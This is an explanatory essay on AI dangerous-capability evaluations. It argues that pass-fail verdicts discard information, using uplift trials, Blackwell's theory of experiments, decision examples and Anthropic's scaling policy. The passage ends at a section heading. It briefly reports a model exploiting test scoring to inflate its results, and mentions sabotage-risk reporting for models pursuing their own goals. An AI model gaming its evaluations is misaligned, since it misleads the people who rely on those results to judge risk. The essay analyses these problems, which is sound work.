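# Information lost when AI safety evaluators must issue pass-fail verdicts

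## From test results to a verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help a person do serious harm, or could do such harm on its own. The developers of the most advanced models run these tests before release, as do government institutes and a few independent organisations. They mainly test for help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research. Many of these developers have also published safety frameworks, which set a level of ability or risk in advance and specify what happens if a model reaches it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a developer may then pause deployment or further development until sufficient safeguards are in place. The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and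 OpenAI.

The threshold is the level fixed in advance. An evaluator is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who tests a model or reviews the argument for its safety. The verdict is the evaluator's statement of which side of the threshold the model falls on. A verdict has two possible values, but the evidence for it usually comes in degrees, such as scores, success rates, ranges or probabilities. The people who act on the verdict, such as boards, regulators, customers and insurers, therefore get a coarse message, meaning one with fewer possible values than the findings behind it. Auditors and credit-rating agencies have sent coarse messages for far longer than AI evaluators have, and economists have developed theories about why experts do so.

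### What the tests produce

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods that the British government's testers use. The quickest is a set of questions that software grades against a rubric, and the result is a percentage. Testers can also give the model software tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer, and count how often it succeeds. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, usually with a single attempt at each scenario. This produces transcripts and professional opinion. The human uplift study is slower still. It compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

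All of these results depend on how the testers run the tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test in which the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded the successes that the model had achieved by exploiting the scoring.

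Uplift studies come closest to measuring what most thresholds are about, but two honest measurements of uplift can differ widely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal lab experience worked alone on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of 76 in the other group (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. However, an analysis added afterwards, which pooled the evidence from all the tasks, estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI access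 reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. More of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer instead of in a lab. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used models from 2025, which are well behind those of December 2026.

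The same approach works outside biology. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the result that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Whether that counts as a large speed-up depends on the threshold someone chooses.

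### One model, from the laboratory to the reader

The developer of Alder, an invented model, has promised extra safeguards if the model can "significantly" help people without specialist training to make a biological weapon. Most real biological thresholds share this basic condition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that all of them require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers must judge for themselves what the word means. Alder's developer decides that "significantly" means doubling a novice's chance of finishing a harmless stand-in task.

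The evaluators recruit 120 novices. Nine of the 60 who have Alder finish the task, as do six of the 60 who have only the internet. On a set of written questions, Alder scores a little above the average specialist. Six biologists also try the model. Four are unimpressed, and two report that it caught a mistake that would have delayed a beginner for weeks.

Some information is lost before any statistical analysis, when each person's result is coded as a pass or a fail. Of the 60 people with Alder, 51 count as failures, whether they gave up on the first day or spoiled the last step. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the laboratory trial, shows how much this can matter. The original yes-or-no coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials for a cloning task, although many had ordered several DNA fragments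 with the right ones somewhere among them. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, but lab notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, about double the rate that the original coding implied, so much of the failure that seemed due to the novices' poor lab skills was due to the models' advice. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the distinction matters for predicting future results.

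In the Alder case, the evaluators turn the counts into an estimated ratio of 1.5 (15% against 10%), with a 95% range from about 0.6 to about 4. If they start with no opinion either way, the trial alone puts the chance of a true doubling at a little under 30%. They then have to combine this result with the question scores and the biologists' impressions, and there is no agreed way to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes getting from test metrics to a judgment about real-world risk as one of the most challenging parts of the work. The two biologists' observation either raises the estimate slightly or has no effect, and the reason behind it stays in the evaluators' file.

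The next step is to compare the best estimate, 1.5, with the threshold, 2. The estimate is lower, but that result leaves out both the range and the distance from the threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is safe enough, has a worked example of the same form: an organisation's threshold is 0.25 and its system's estimated risk score is 0.18, so the system is acceptable for deployment. A score of 0.02 or 0.249 would have led to the same conclusion. Risk management does not require this loss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that typically has five stages, from planning to mitigation. One stage, analysis, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and the next, evaluation, compares the result with criteria fixed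 beforehand. The analysis still exists after the comparison, but someone has to decide to pass it on.

The evaluators now write in their verdict that Alder does not reach the threshold. A reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell that "significantly" meant a doubling, or that the comparison was with internet search. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds a similar gap in industry thresholds, which often do not specify whether they concern the model's raw ability or its ability when used by a particular user, such as a novice or an expert.

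The reader also cannot tell from the verdict where the burden of proof lay. Alder's evaluators asked whether their best estimate was over the threshold. If the framework had required a rule-out (a finding that the model is clearly below the threshold), the same results from the 120 novices would have led to the opposite outcome, because a range that runs up to 4 does not exclude a doubling. But failing to get a rule-out would not have shown that Alder was above the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common reasoning flaws that reviewers find, and a bare "does not reach" can lead readers to make the same mistake.

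Finally, people act on the verdict. A software firm builds a laboratory assistant on Alder, an insurer prices the firm's policy, and a regulator turns to other matters. The same day, they all read an identically worded verdict on a second invented model, Birch. In a far larger trial, Birch's ratio was 1.05, with a range from 0.8 to 1.4, so the chance that it doubles a novice's success is close to zero. Pooling means sending the same message for different findings, so that the reader cannot tell them apart. If half the models with this verdict were like Alder and half like Birch, a sensible reader would put the chance of a doubling at about 14% for each model, which is half the right figure for Alder and far too high for Birch. The AI Security Institute wants its tests to avoid this: even when a model has not crossed a threshold, "it is vital to know how close it is to being crossed".

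### Why the message comes out coarse

The same two-valued verdict can have three quite different causes, and a better form cures only one of them.

Sometimes information is lost because of the report form. Alder's evaluators knew the ratio, the range and the rough odds. If their form had only a box for "below" and a box for "above", they could not record this, and adding space for a range would fix the problem immediately.

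Changing the reporting format cannot make up for thin evidence. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Given the actual completion rates, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Nine successes were too few for a precise answer in any format, though a less restrictive one would still have let them show readers how wide the range was. The evidence could not have supported a finer grade, such as "risk level 3 of 10". Larger trials, better tests and some agreement on how to combine the results would help. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would settle whether a model has reached the biological threshold.

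Some evaluators have a graded finding and room to report it, but prefer not to. Their motives may be respectable. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explains that the institute cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. But evaluators may also fear that "a 30% chance" will look foolish a year later, or that a frank paragraph will lose them the next contract. If they are given a ten-point scale, their reports may still cluster on two of the points. They would disclose more only if the consequences for them changed or someone else could check their work.

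These cases look alike from outside, though there are sometimes clues. If the working papers contain a range and the published report does not, lack of evidence was not the reason for omitting it. If the form has a comments field that evaluators habitually leave blank, the form was probably not the reason either. The causes also reinforce each other. Until people agree on what counts as "significant" uplift, an evaluator with weak evidence can defend either verdict, which leaves plenty of room for preference to influence the choice.

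### Who reports and who reads

The developer wants to release the model and have outsiders believe it is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company racing on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own systems are too risky to release. Developers do have reasons to want bad news early. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), lists protection against blind spots and validation of its safety claims among the benefits of outside testing. But a short, clean verdict is more useful for a launch announcement than a page of ranges.

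Internal evaluators work for the developer and usually have the best view of the evidence, including the failed runs and the arguments over scoring. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on these teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

Outside evaluators are more independent than a developer's own staff but have less access. They want a reputation for sound judgment, and they also want companies to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, mostly under confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that uses non-public information. Government institutes are a partial exception because taxpayers fund them, but they too need a company's cooperation to test a model before release.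 The British institute does not issue verdicts. Its tests, it wrote in its first-year review, are not "government safety certificates", and it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

Readers also need different things from an evaluation. A board deciding whether to release a model may need little more than a yes or no at that point. Insurers need standardised figures to set prices. Companies that build on a model would like to rely on somebody else's assessment instead of running their own, and governments want to know if, when and how to step in. Brundage and colleagues propose full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

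Most readers today get a summary that they cannot check. Fortune (2026) wrote that consumers, businesses and governments "simply have to trust what the AI labs say about these tests". That makes a verdict close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no effort to send and that the receiver cannot check on arrival. The tests may have cost millions, but that money is spent whichever verdict the evaluator reports. Cheap talk can still be honest and useful, especially when sender and receiver want the same thing. When they want different things, the receiver has reason to discount the finer distinctions in a report, even if every word is true. Transcripts that outsiders can score, or a test that a rival laboratory can rerun, are not cheap talk, because they would expose a false report. But evaluators often have good reason to keep those materials private, particularly when the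 tests concern biological weapons.

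## How much a pass-fail verdict discards, and for whom

An honest evaluator whom everyone believes can still leave readers worse off by giving them a verdict instead of the evidence behind it. The harm depends on what each reader has to decide. Suppose an insurer demands extra safeguards whenever the chance that a model doubles a novice's success is above 20%. With the full results, it would demand them for Alder, where the chance is a little under 30%, but not for Birch. With only the two identical verdicts, it puts the chance at about 14% for each model and demands nothing. An insurer with a 10% threshold makes the opposite mistake and demands unnecessary safeguards for Birch. An insurer with a 50% threshold would demand nothing for either model even with the full results, so it loses nothing by seeing only the verdicts.

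### Blackwell's ordering

David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) sets out the general rule behind these cases. It describes an experiment as a set of probability distributions over possible observations, one for each possible state of the world. If a model is either dangerous or harmless, one distribution gives how often dangerous models get each test score, and the other gives how often harmless models do. A decision problem is a set of actions, each with a known loss in each state. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for every possible set of actions, a statistician can use A to achieve any pattern of average losses across the states that B allows.

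Nobody can check every decision problem, so Blackwell gave a test that involves only the experiments. Experiment A is sufficient for experiment B if someone who has A's result could generate a result just like B's by following a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness, without learning anything more about the world. He proved that A is then always at least as informative as B. Economists now call B a garbling of A. A pass-fail verdict is the simplest kind of garbling, because the score and the threshold determine the verdict without any randomness.

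A reader who has the evidence can compute the verdict and act on that alone, so on average they do at least as well as a reader who has only the verdict. They do better if some detail in the evidence changes their choice.

The reverse also holds. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the general form, that B is a garbling of A exactly when everyone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability does at least as well with A as with B, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to lose. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the reverse only for two states of the world. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) also removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes, so the result covers scores on a continuous scale.

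If B is not a garbling of A, some reader is better off with B than with A. This applies to verdicts at different thresholds. A model that fails at a threshold of 5% may pass or fail at 15%, and a model that passes at 15% may pass or fail at 5%. So neither verdict can replace the other, and each suits some readers better.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an equivalent condition in terms of beliefs, which is that the more informative experiment spreads a reader's possible later beliefs further apart, whatever the reader believed at the start. When the insurers see the full results, their estimates for Alder and Birch are far apart, but when they see only the verdict, the estimates are equal.

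The theorem assumes that the reader decides alone, understands how the evidence came about and can study it without effort or expense. It does not cover cases where other people react to what the reader learns, such as when a developer changes its tests because it knows the findings will be public. It also gives only the direction of the loss, which can be any size from zero upwards.

### How much a single cut removes

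Suppose that a model's danger runs from 0 to 1 and that, before the test, a reader considers every value equally likely. One way to measure the reader's uncertainty is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is 1/12 here. An evaluator then reports only whether the model is above or below 0.5. The variance within either half is (1/2)²/12, or 1/48, which is a quarter of the original, so the verdict removes 75% of the variance.

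If the evaluator instead uses k bands of equal width, the report removes 1 − 1/k² of the original variance and leaves 1/k². Three bands remove 89%, four 94%, five 96% and ten 99%. Adding two or three grades therefore recovers most of what a well-placed verdict discards. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a note for medical researchers, Altman and Royston (2006) likewise observe that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups.

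But a single cut can remove at most 75% of the variance here. A cut at c removes 3c(1 − c) of it, which falls to 27% at 0.9. Nine in ten models then pass, and a reader who learns that a model has passed knows only that its danger is between 0 and 0.9, so their best estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.45.

Measuring the information in bits gives a similar result. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and a verdict with the cut at 0.5 carries the same amount. With the cut at 0.9, a verdict carries 0.47 bits on average. A fail carries 3.3 bits because it is rare, but nine verdicts in ten are passes, which carry only 0.15 bits each. At 0.99 the average falls to 0.08 bits. Developers hope few models will reach a threshold for catastrophic danger, so cuts at 0.9 or 0.99 are probably closer to real practice than a cut at 0.5, and with those cuts readers learn very little from most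 verdicts.

Real measurements usually cluster around an average instead of spreading evenly. In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated the same quantity for a bell curve. The table compares his figures with those for an even spread.

| Where the cut falls on the bell curve | Share of models that pass | Variance removed, even spread | Variance removed, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
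| At the mean | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 69% | 64% | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 84% | 40% | 44% |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 93% | 19% | 27% |

Cohen calculated how many cases psychologists waste when they split a graduated scale in two and then look for a correlation with something else. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting it. Splitting the scale at the mean lowers the chance to 57%, which the unsplit data would have given with only 50 people. If the split is one standard deviation above the mean, the 80 people are equivalent to only 35 with unsplit data. For an 80% chance, a researcher who splits at the mean needs 133 people instead of 84. Altman and Royston estimate that splitting at the median is equivalent to losing about a third of the data. They also describe a model of a liver disease that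 explained 31% more of the variation between patients when its builders kept one blood measurement continuous instead of splitting it.

The same arithmetic will apply when researchers eventually check whether dangerous-capability tests predict real incidents. If the public record for 80 models contains only verdicts, they will have the equivalent of 50 models at best. If incidents are also recorded only as yes or no, the equivalent falls to 32, by Cohen's figures for splitting both measures at their means. It would also be hard to judge from the verdicts whether the threshold was in the right place, because nobody could apply a different one to the same results.

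Medical researchers often accept this loss of information. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a blog post, describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials, two-thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials were larger on average than the trials with a numerical outcome, but they had larger standard errors and fewer of their results were statistically significant. Some outcomes, such as death, are naturally yes-or-no, but in many of the trials researchers had measured something on a scale and then split it into two categories, losing information they could have kept.

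Cohen argues that splitting a crude measure leaves its measurement error in place and adds a second error by treating everyone on one side as equal. He therefore calls it a misconception that a measure can be too crude to deserve finer treatment, a common defence of splitting that an AI evaluator might well use for a novice trial with nine successes. He does allow for exceptions. If the true relationship is a step, with all the change happening at one point, a split in the right place can even do better than the raw score. Lopez-Ayala, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with continuous variables and modelling non-linear associations in healthcare data*, note that such jumps are rare in nature but do occur where a law creates them, as with the voting age. A safety threshold is partly of this kind, because the developer's obligations jump there even if the danger doesn't.

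A split can also hide the shape of a relationship. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues used the glucose level in the fluid around the brain to predict whether 501 patients with meningitis had the bacterial or the viral type. When they split glucose at the median, the bacterial type looked more likely below the median than above it. A flexible curve showed that it was least likely at about 75 milligrams per decilitre and more likely at both lower and higher levels, which neither the split nor a straight line could reveal.

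### Readers with different stakes

Variance weights every part of the scale equally, but readers care only about differences that would change what they do. In the next example, a model has a 0.5, 2, 4, 10 or 30% probability of causing some harm, and all five values are equally likely before the test. The evaluator learns the true probability and issues a "fail" if it is above 5%. The harm would be a loss of 100 for any reader.

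The harm would cost each of the three readers 100, but they differ in how much they must spend to prevent it. An extra filter costs the software firm 1, and having staff check the model's output costs the hospital 5. The manufacturer would have to replace the model, which costs 15. Each precaution works perfectly, so a reader who wants to keep average costs down should take it whenever the probability of harm times 100 is more than the precaution costs. The cutoff is 1% for the firm, 5% for the hospital and 15% for the manufacturer.

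A reader who learns only that the model passed knows that the probability is 0.5%, 2% or 4%, which averages about 2.2%. If the model failed, the probability is 10% or 30%, which averages 20%.

| Reader | Cost of precaution | Average cost with no report | With the verdict | With the probability | Loss from seeing only the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
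| Hospital | 5 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Manufacturer | 15 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

The software firm switches on the filter after a pass as well as a fail, because 2.2% is still above its cutoff of 1%. It therefore loses 1 every time. If it knew the probability, it would leave the filter off at 0.5% and accept an expected loss of 0.5. That would save 0.5 in one case out of five, or 0.1 on average. The saving is small because using the filter causes only a small loss, but it is all the evaluation could have been worth to the firm. The pass-fail verdict is worth nothing to the firm, which would have switched on the filter without any report.

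The hospital checks the output after a fail and not after a pass. It would do the same if it knew the exact probability, since 0.5, 2 and 4% are all below its cutoff and 10 and 30% are both above it. The evaluator has already made the hospital's comparison, using the same dividing line. Any other reader with a cutoff between 4 and 10% also loses nothing, even if that cutoff differs from the evaluator's threshold, because no possible finding lies between the two.

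The manufacturer replaces the model after a fail because the average probability, 20%, is above its cutoff of 15%. But in half of those cases the true probability is only 10%, so the manufacturer pays 15 to avoid an expected loss of 10. This wastes 5 one time in five, or 1.0 on average. A reader whose precaution costs 20 loses the most from seeing only the verdict, which saves it nothing, while the exact probability would save it 2.0 on average.

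Moving the threshold to 15% shifts a loss from the manufacturer to the hospital. The manufacturer now loses nothing, but a pass covers everything from 0.5 to 10%. The average for a pass is then 4.1%, so the hospital no longer checks the output of a model at 10%, and it loses the 1.0 that the manufacturer previously lost. The software firm still loses 0.1. Each threshold suits the reader who would have chosen it, but a report with four bands, divided at 1, 5 and 15%, would serve all three readers as well as the exact probability would.

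Weather forecasters have studied the same problem for decades. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* examines forecasts, made five days ahead by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. It measures a forecast's value to each user as a share of what perfect foresight would save them. A single yes-or-no forecast provided at most 40% of those savings, and only to users whose precautions cost about 0.3 times the loss they prevented. Users whose precautions cost less than 0.2 or more than 0.6 times that loss gained nothing from the forecast.

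The centre also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points that together give a probability of rain. When each user acted at the probability that suited them, everyone did better than with the yes-or-no forecast, and the forecasts helped a much wider range of users. Much of that benefit disappeared when Richardson applied one probability cutoff to everybody. A later ECMWF article found that the ensemble was also worth more than the centre's single high-resolution forecast at every ratio of cost to loss.

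The users whom the yes-or-no rain forecast failed were not unusual. Richardson lists ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All are below 0.2. Like the software firm, many readers of AI evaluations may have a cheap precaution and a large possible loss, although nobody seems to have measured their costs.

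These gains depend on the probabilities being reliable, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Murphy, a meteorologist, showed that reliable probability forecasts beat yes-or-no forecasts across the range of users, but that unreliable ones can leave some users worse off. In the examples he examined, moderate unreliability rarely reversed the result. Forecasters can correct a consistent bias by comparing past probabilities with what happened. AI evaluators have few or no catastrophes to compare their probabilities with, so readers have less reason to take a 4% estimate literally from them than from a weather service.

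### Combining several evaluations

A pass-fail verdict can contain everything a reader needs when it is the only verdict, but omit something they need once there is a second. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and the threshold for a fail is 5%. Two evaluators run different tests, and each gets a worrying result that is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

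The calculation is simplest in odds. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and a fail requires odds about 5.2 times higher. One worrying result multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 99, which is a 3.9% chance, so each evaluator, starting from 1% and using only their own test, issues a pass. The two results together multiply the odds by 16, to 16 to 99, which is a 13.9% chance and therefore a fail.

A reader who sees two passes and no fails may well feel safer than after one pass. How much information the verdicts discard depends on what else the tests could have found. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and that each test gives either a reassuring result or a worrying one, which comes up for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. A reassuring result divides the odds of danger by four, which lowers the chance to about 0.25%. But one test alone leads to a pass whichever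 result it gives, so the reader should stay at 1% after two passes, or after ten. Someone who saw five worrying results behind those passes would put the chance at 91%.

If the hospital, with its cutoff of 5%, sees only one test, it loses nothing by getting the verdict instead of the full result, because neither outcome would lead it to act. With the full results of both tests, it would act when both were worrying, and its average cost per model would fall from 1.00 to 0.59. Two pass verdicts leave the cost at 1.00. Blackwell proved that his ordering still holds when tests are combined, so if each set of full results is sufficient for its verdict, then the full results together are sufficient for the verdicts together. But the hospital's loss from getting verdicts is large for the two tests together, even though it is zero for each test alone.

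Multiplying the odds twice is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the other once we know whether the model is dangerous. If both evaluators used the same questions, the second result might change the 3.9% little or not at all. The reader needs to know how much the tests overlap, which a pair of verdicts doesn't show.

In reviews of medical evidence, vote counting means sorting studies into those that found a statistically significant effect and those that did not, then comparing the totals. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call this method unacceptable in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers. Two studies can find exactly the same effect but get different votes because one had more patients. McKenzie and Brennan also cite a proof that the chance of detecting a real effect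 by counting votes tends towards zero as more studies are added, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

McKenzie and Brennan prefer meta-analysis, which averages the effects and gives more weight to precise studies. It needs an estimate and a measure of its precision from each study. If only P values are available, reviewers can combine those instead. A P value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. Two trials with one-sided P values of 0.08 are both above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the chapter's method gives a combined value of about 0.04.

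Pooling can also be reassuring. Alder's single trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. If twelve evaluators each ran a trial of the same size and got the same counts, someone who saw only the verdicts would learn that all twelve trials had failed to rule out a doubling. The pooled data would show that Alder raises novices' success rate by a factor of between about 1.1 and just under 2. That range rules out a doubling and also establishes that Alder helps novices somewhat, which no single trial had done. A developer with a fairly safe model therefore has its own reason to want the numbers published.

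### Trends and uncertainty

When evaluators test successive models from the same developer, the trend in the results can matter as much as the latest result. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% for the first model, 2% for the second and 4% for the third, and the threshold is 5%. Readers who see those numbers will expect about 8% for the next model and can start preparing. Readers who see only three passes have no warning that the next model is likely to fail. If they start building safeguards only after it fails, and the safeguards take six months to build, they won't have them until six months after the verdict.

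Altman and Royston point out that a split makes people just on either side of the line look very different when they are very similar. A rise from 4.9 to 5.1% changes the verdict, while a rise from 0.5 to 4%, eight times as much danger, does not. A developer whose models have stopped getting more dangerous gets the same run of passes as one whose models are about to cross the line.

A verdict also doesn't show how certain an estimate is. One model might have a well-measured 4% probability of harm. For another, 4% might be the average of two possibilities, an 80% chance that the true figure is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 16%. Both models pass if the threshold is 5%. A reader who must make a single, immediate decision and cares only about average loss should treat them the same, because the expected loss is 4 in both cases.

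The difference matters if the reader can wait for another test. Suppose a further study would settle the second model's true figure. The hospital would then check the output if the figure was 16%, at a cost of 5, and skip the checks if it was 1%, with an expected loss of 1. Its average cost would fall from 4 to 1.8, so the study is worth up to 2.2 to the hospital. A further study of the well-measured model is worth nothing, since it would only confirm the 4%. Someone who knows only that both models passed cannot tell which one to spend the testing budget on.

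The difference also matters to a reader who is exposed to the same model many times. An insurer that covers 100 separate users of the well-measured model can expect about four claims. With the other model, it will probably get either about one claim or about sixteen, depending on which figure is true. The average is still four, but the insurer needs enough money in reserve for sixteen.

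## How AI companies' safety policies turn evidence into levels

An insurer that cannot tell a well-measured 4% from an uncertain one has to rely on how the developer handled its own uncertainty. In their safety frameworks, the largest developers try to decide in advance how they will handle it. These frameworks differ most in how they treat a model that may or may not have crossed a threshold, which has become common among the strongest models.

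### Anthropic's original if-then rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model had a certain ability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic was supposed to stop. As recently as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

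The early policy also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to let tests give warning before a model reached the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, could not predict such margins confidently with its techniques, and had relied on rough predictions instead. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. An evaluator who wanted to publish a model's distance from the threshold would have had no reliable figure.

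The first hard case came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed its biological threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. The new safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In effect, Anthropic treated this uncertainty the same way as a confirmed crossing. Someone who knew only that ASL-3 was in force could not have told which of the two had led to it, though Anthropic was open about the reason.

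Acting on a possibility makes sense when the precaution is a small burden, as with the software firm that switches on its filter at a 1% chance of harm. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but it doubted that this would hold for higher levels. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which called the highest standard of security "currently not possible". If a developer can't put a threshold's safeguards in place, and it assumes a model has crossed the threshold whenever it can't rule that out, it has to stop work on every model in doubt, which gives its evaluators a strong reason not to express doubts.

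By early 2026, the ability in doubt was AI research. Anthropic's threshold at the time, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

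Anthropic therefore wrote a report on the risks, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. It argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Although the verdict was no, readers received more than fifty pages of the kind of argument that the policy required only after a yes.

### Version 3.0 and the zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. In the announcement, it explained that when a model reached a threshold, it had planned to apply the safeguards itself and hoped to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. In practice, some models clearly came close to a threshold, but Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to show decisively whether they had passed it.

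Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Claude models now pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time it finished. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the same problem.

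Anthropic conceded that its precautionary decisions had done little to influence others. It wrote that its internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 5% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, while a government would regulate the whole industry only at 50%. When the company announces its safeguards, the government learns only that the company puts the chance at 5% or more. It can't tell whether the estimate is 10% or 60%, although it would want to act at 60%. Publishing the estimate would solve this if the company had one that others would believe. Anthropic's account suggests that it had no such estimate for biology, so much of the information loss came from weak evidence.

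The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It also promised a roadmap of publicly stated safety goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a risk report every three to six months. In a risk report, a developer publicly argues how much risk its models pose and assigns an overall level. The level accounts for both the models' abilities and the safeguards, so it describes the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. A capability verdict is only one step in reaching it.

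Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still sets thresholds. It took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The threshold for AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise have expected, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

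The policy gives a numerical example of doubling. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company progressing at 1.9 times the normal rate would gain about 65-fold in a year but remain below the doubling threshold, so it would receive the same bare verdict as a company still gaining ninefold.

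The number 81 also looks more exact than the judgment behind it. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so Anthropic's staff must estimate it and then decide how much of the difference is due to automation. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### "Very low" and "low"

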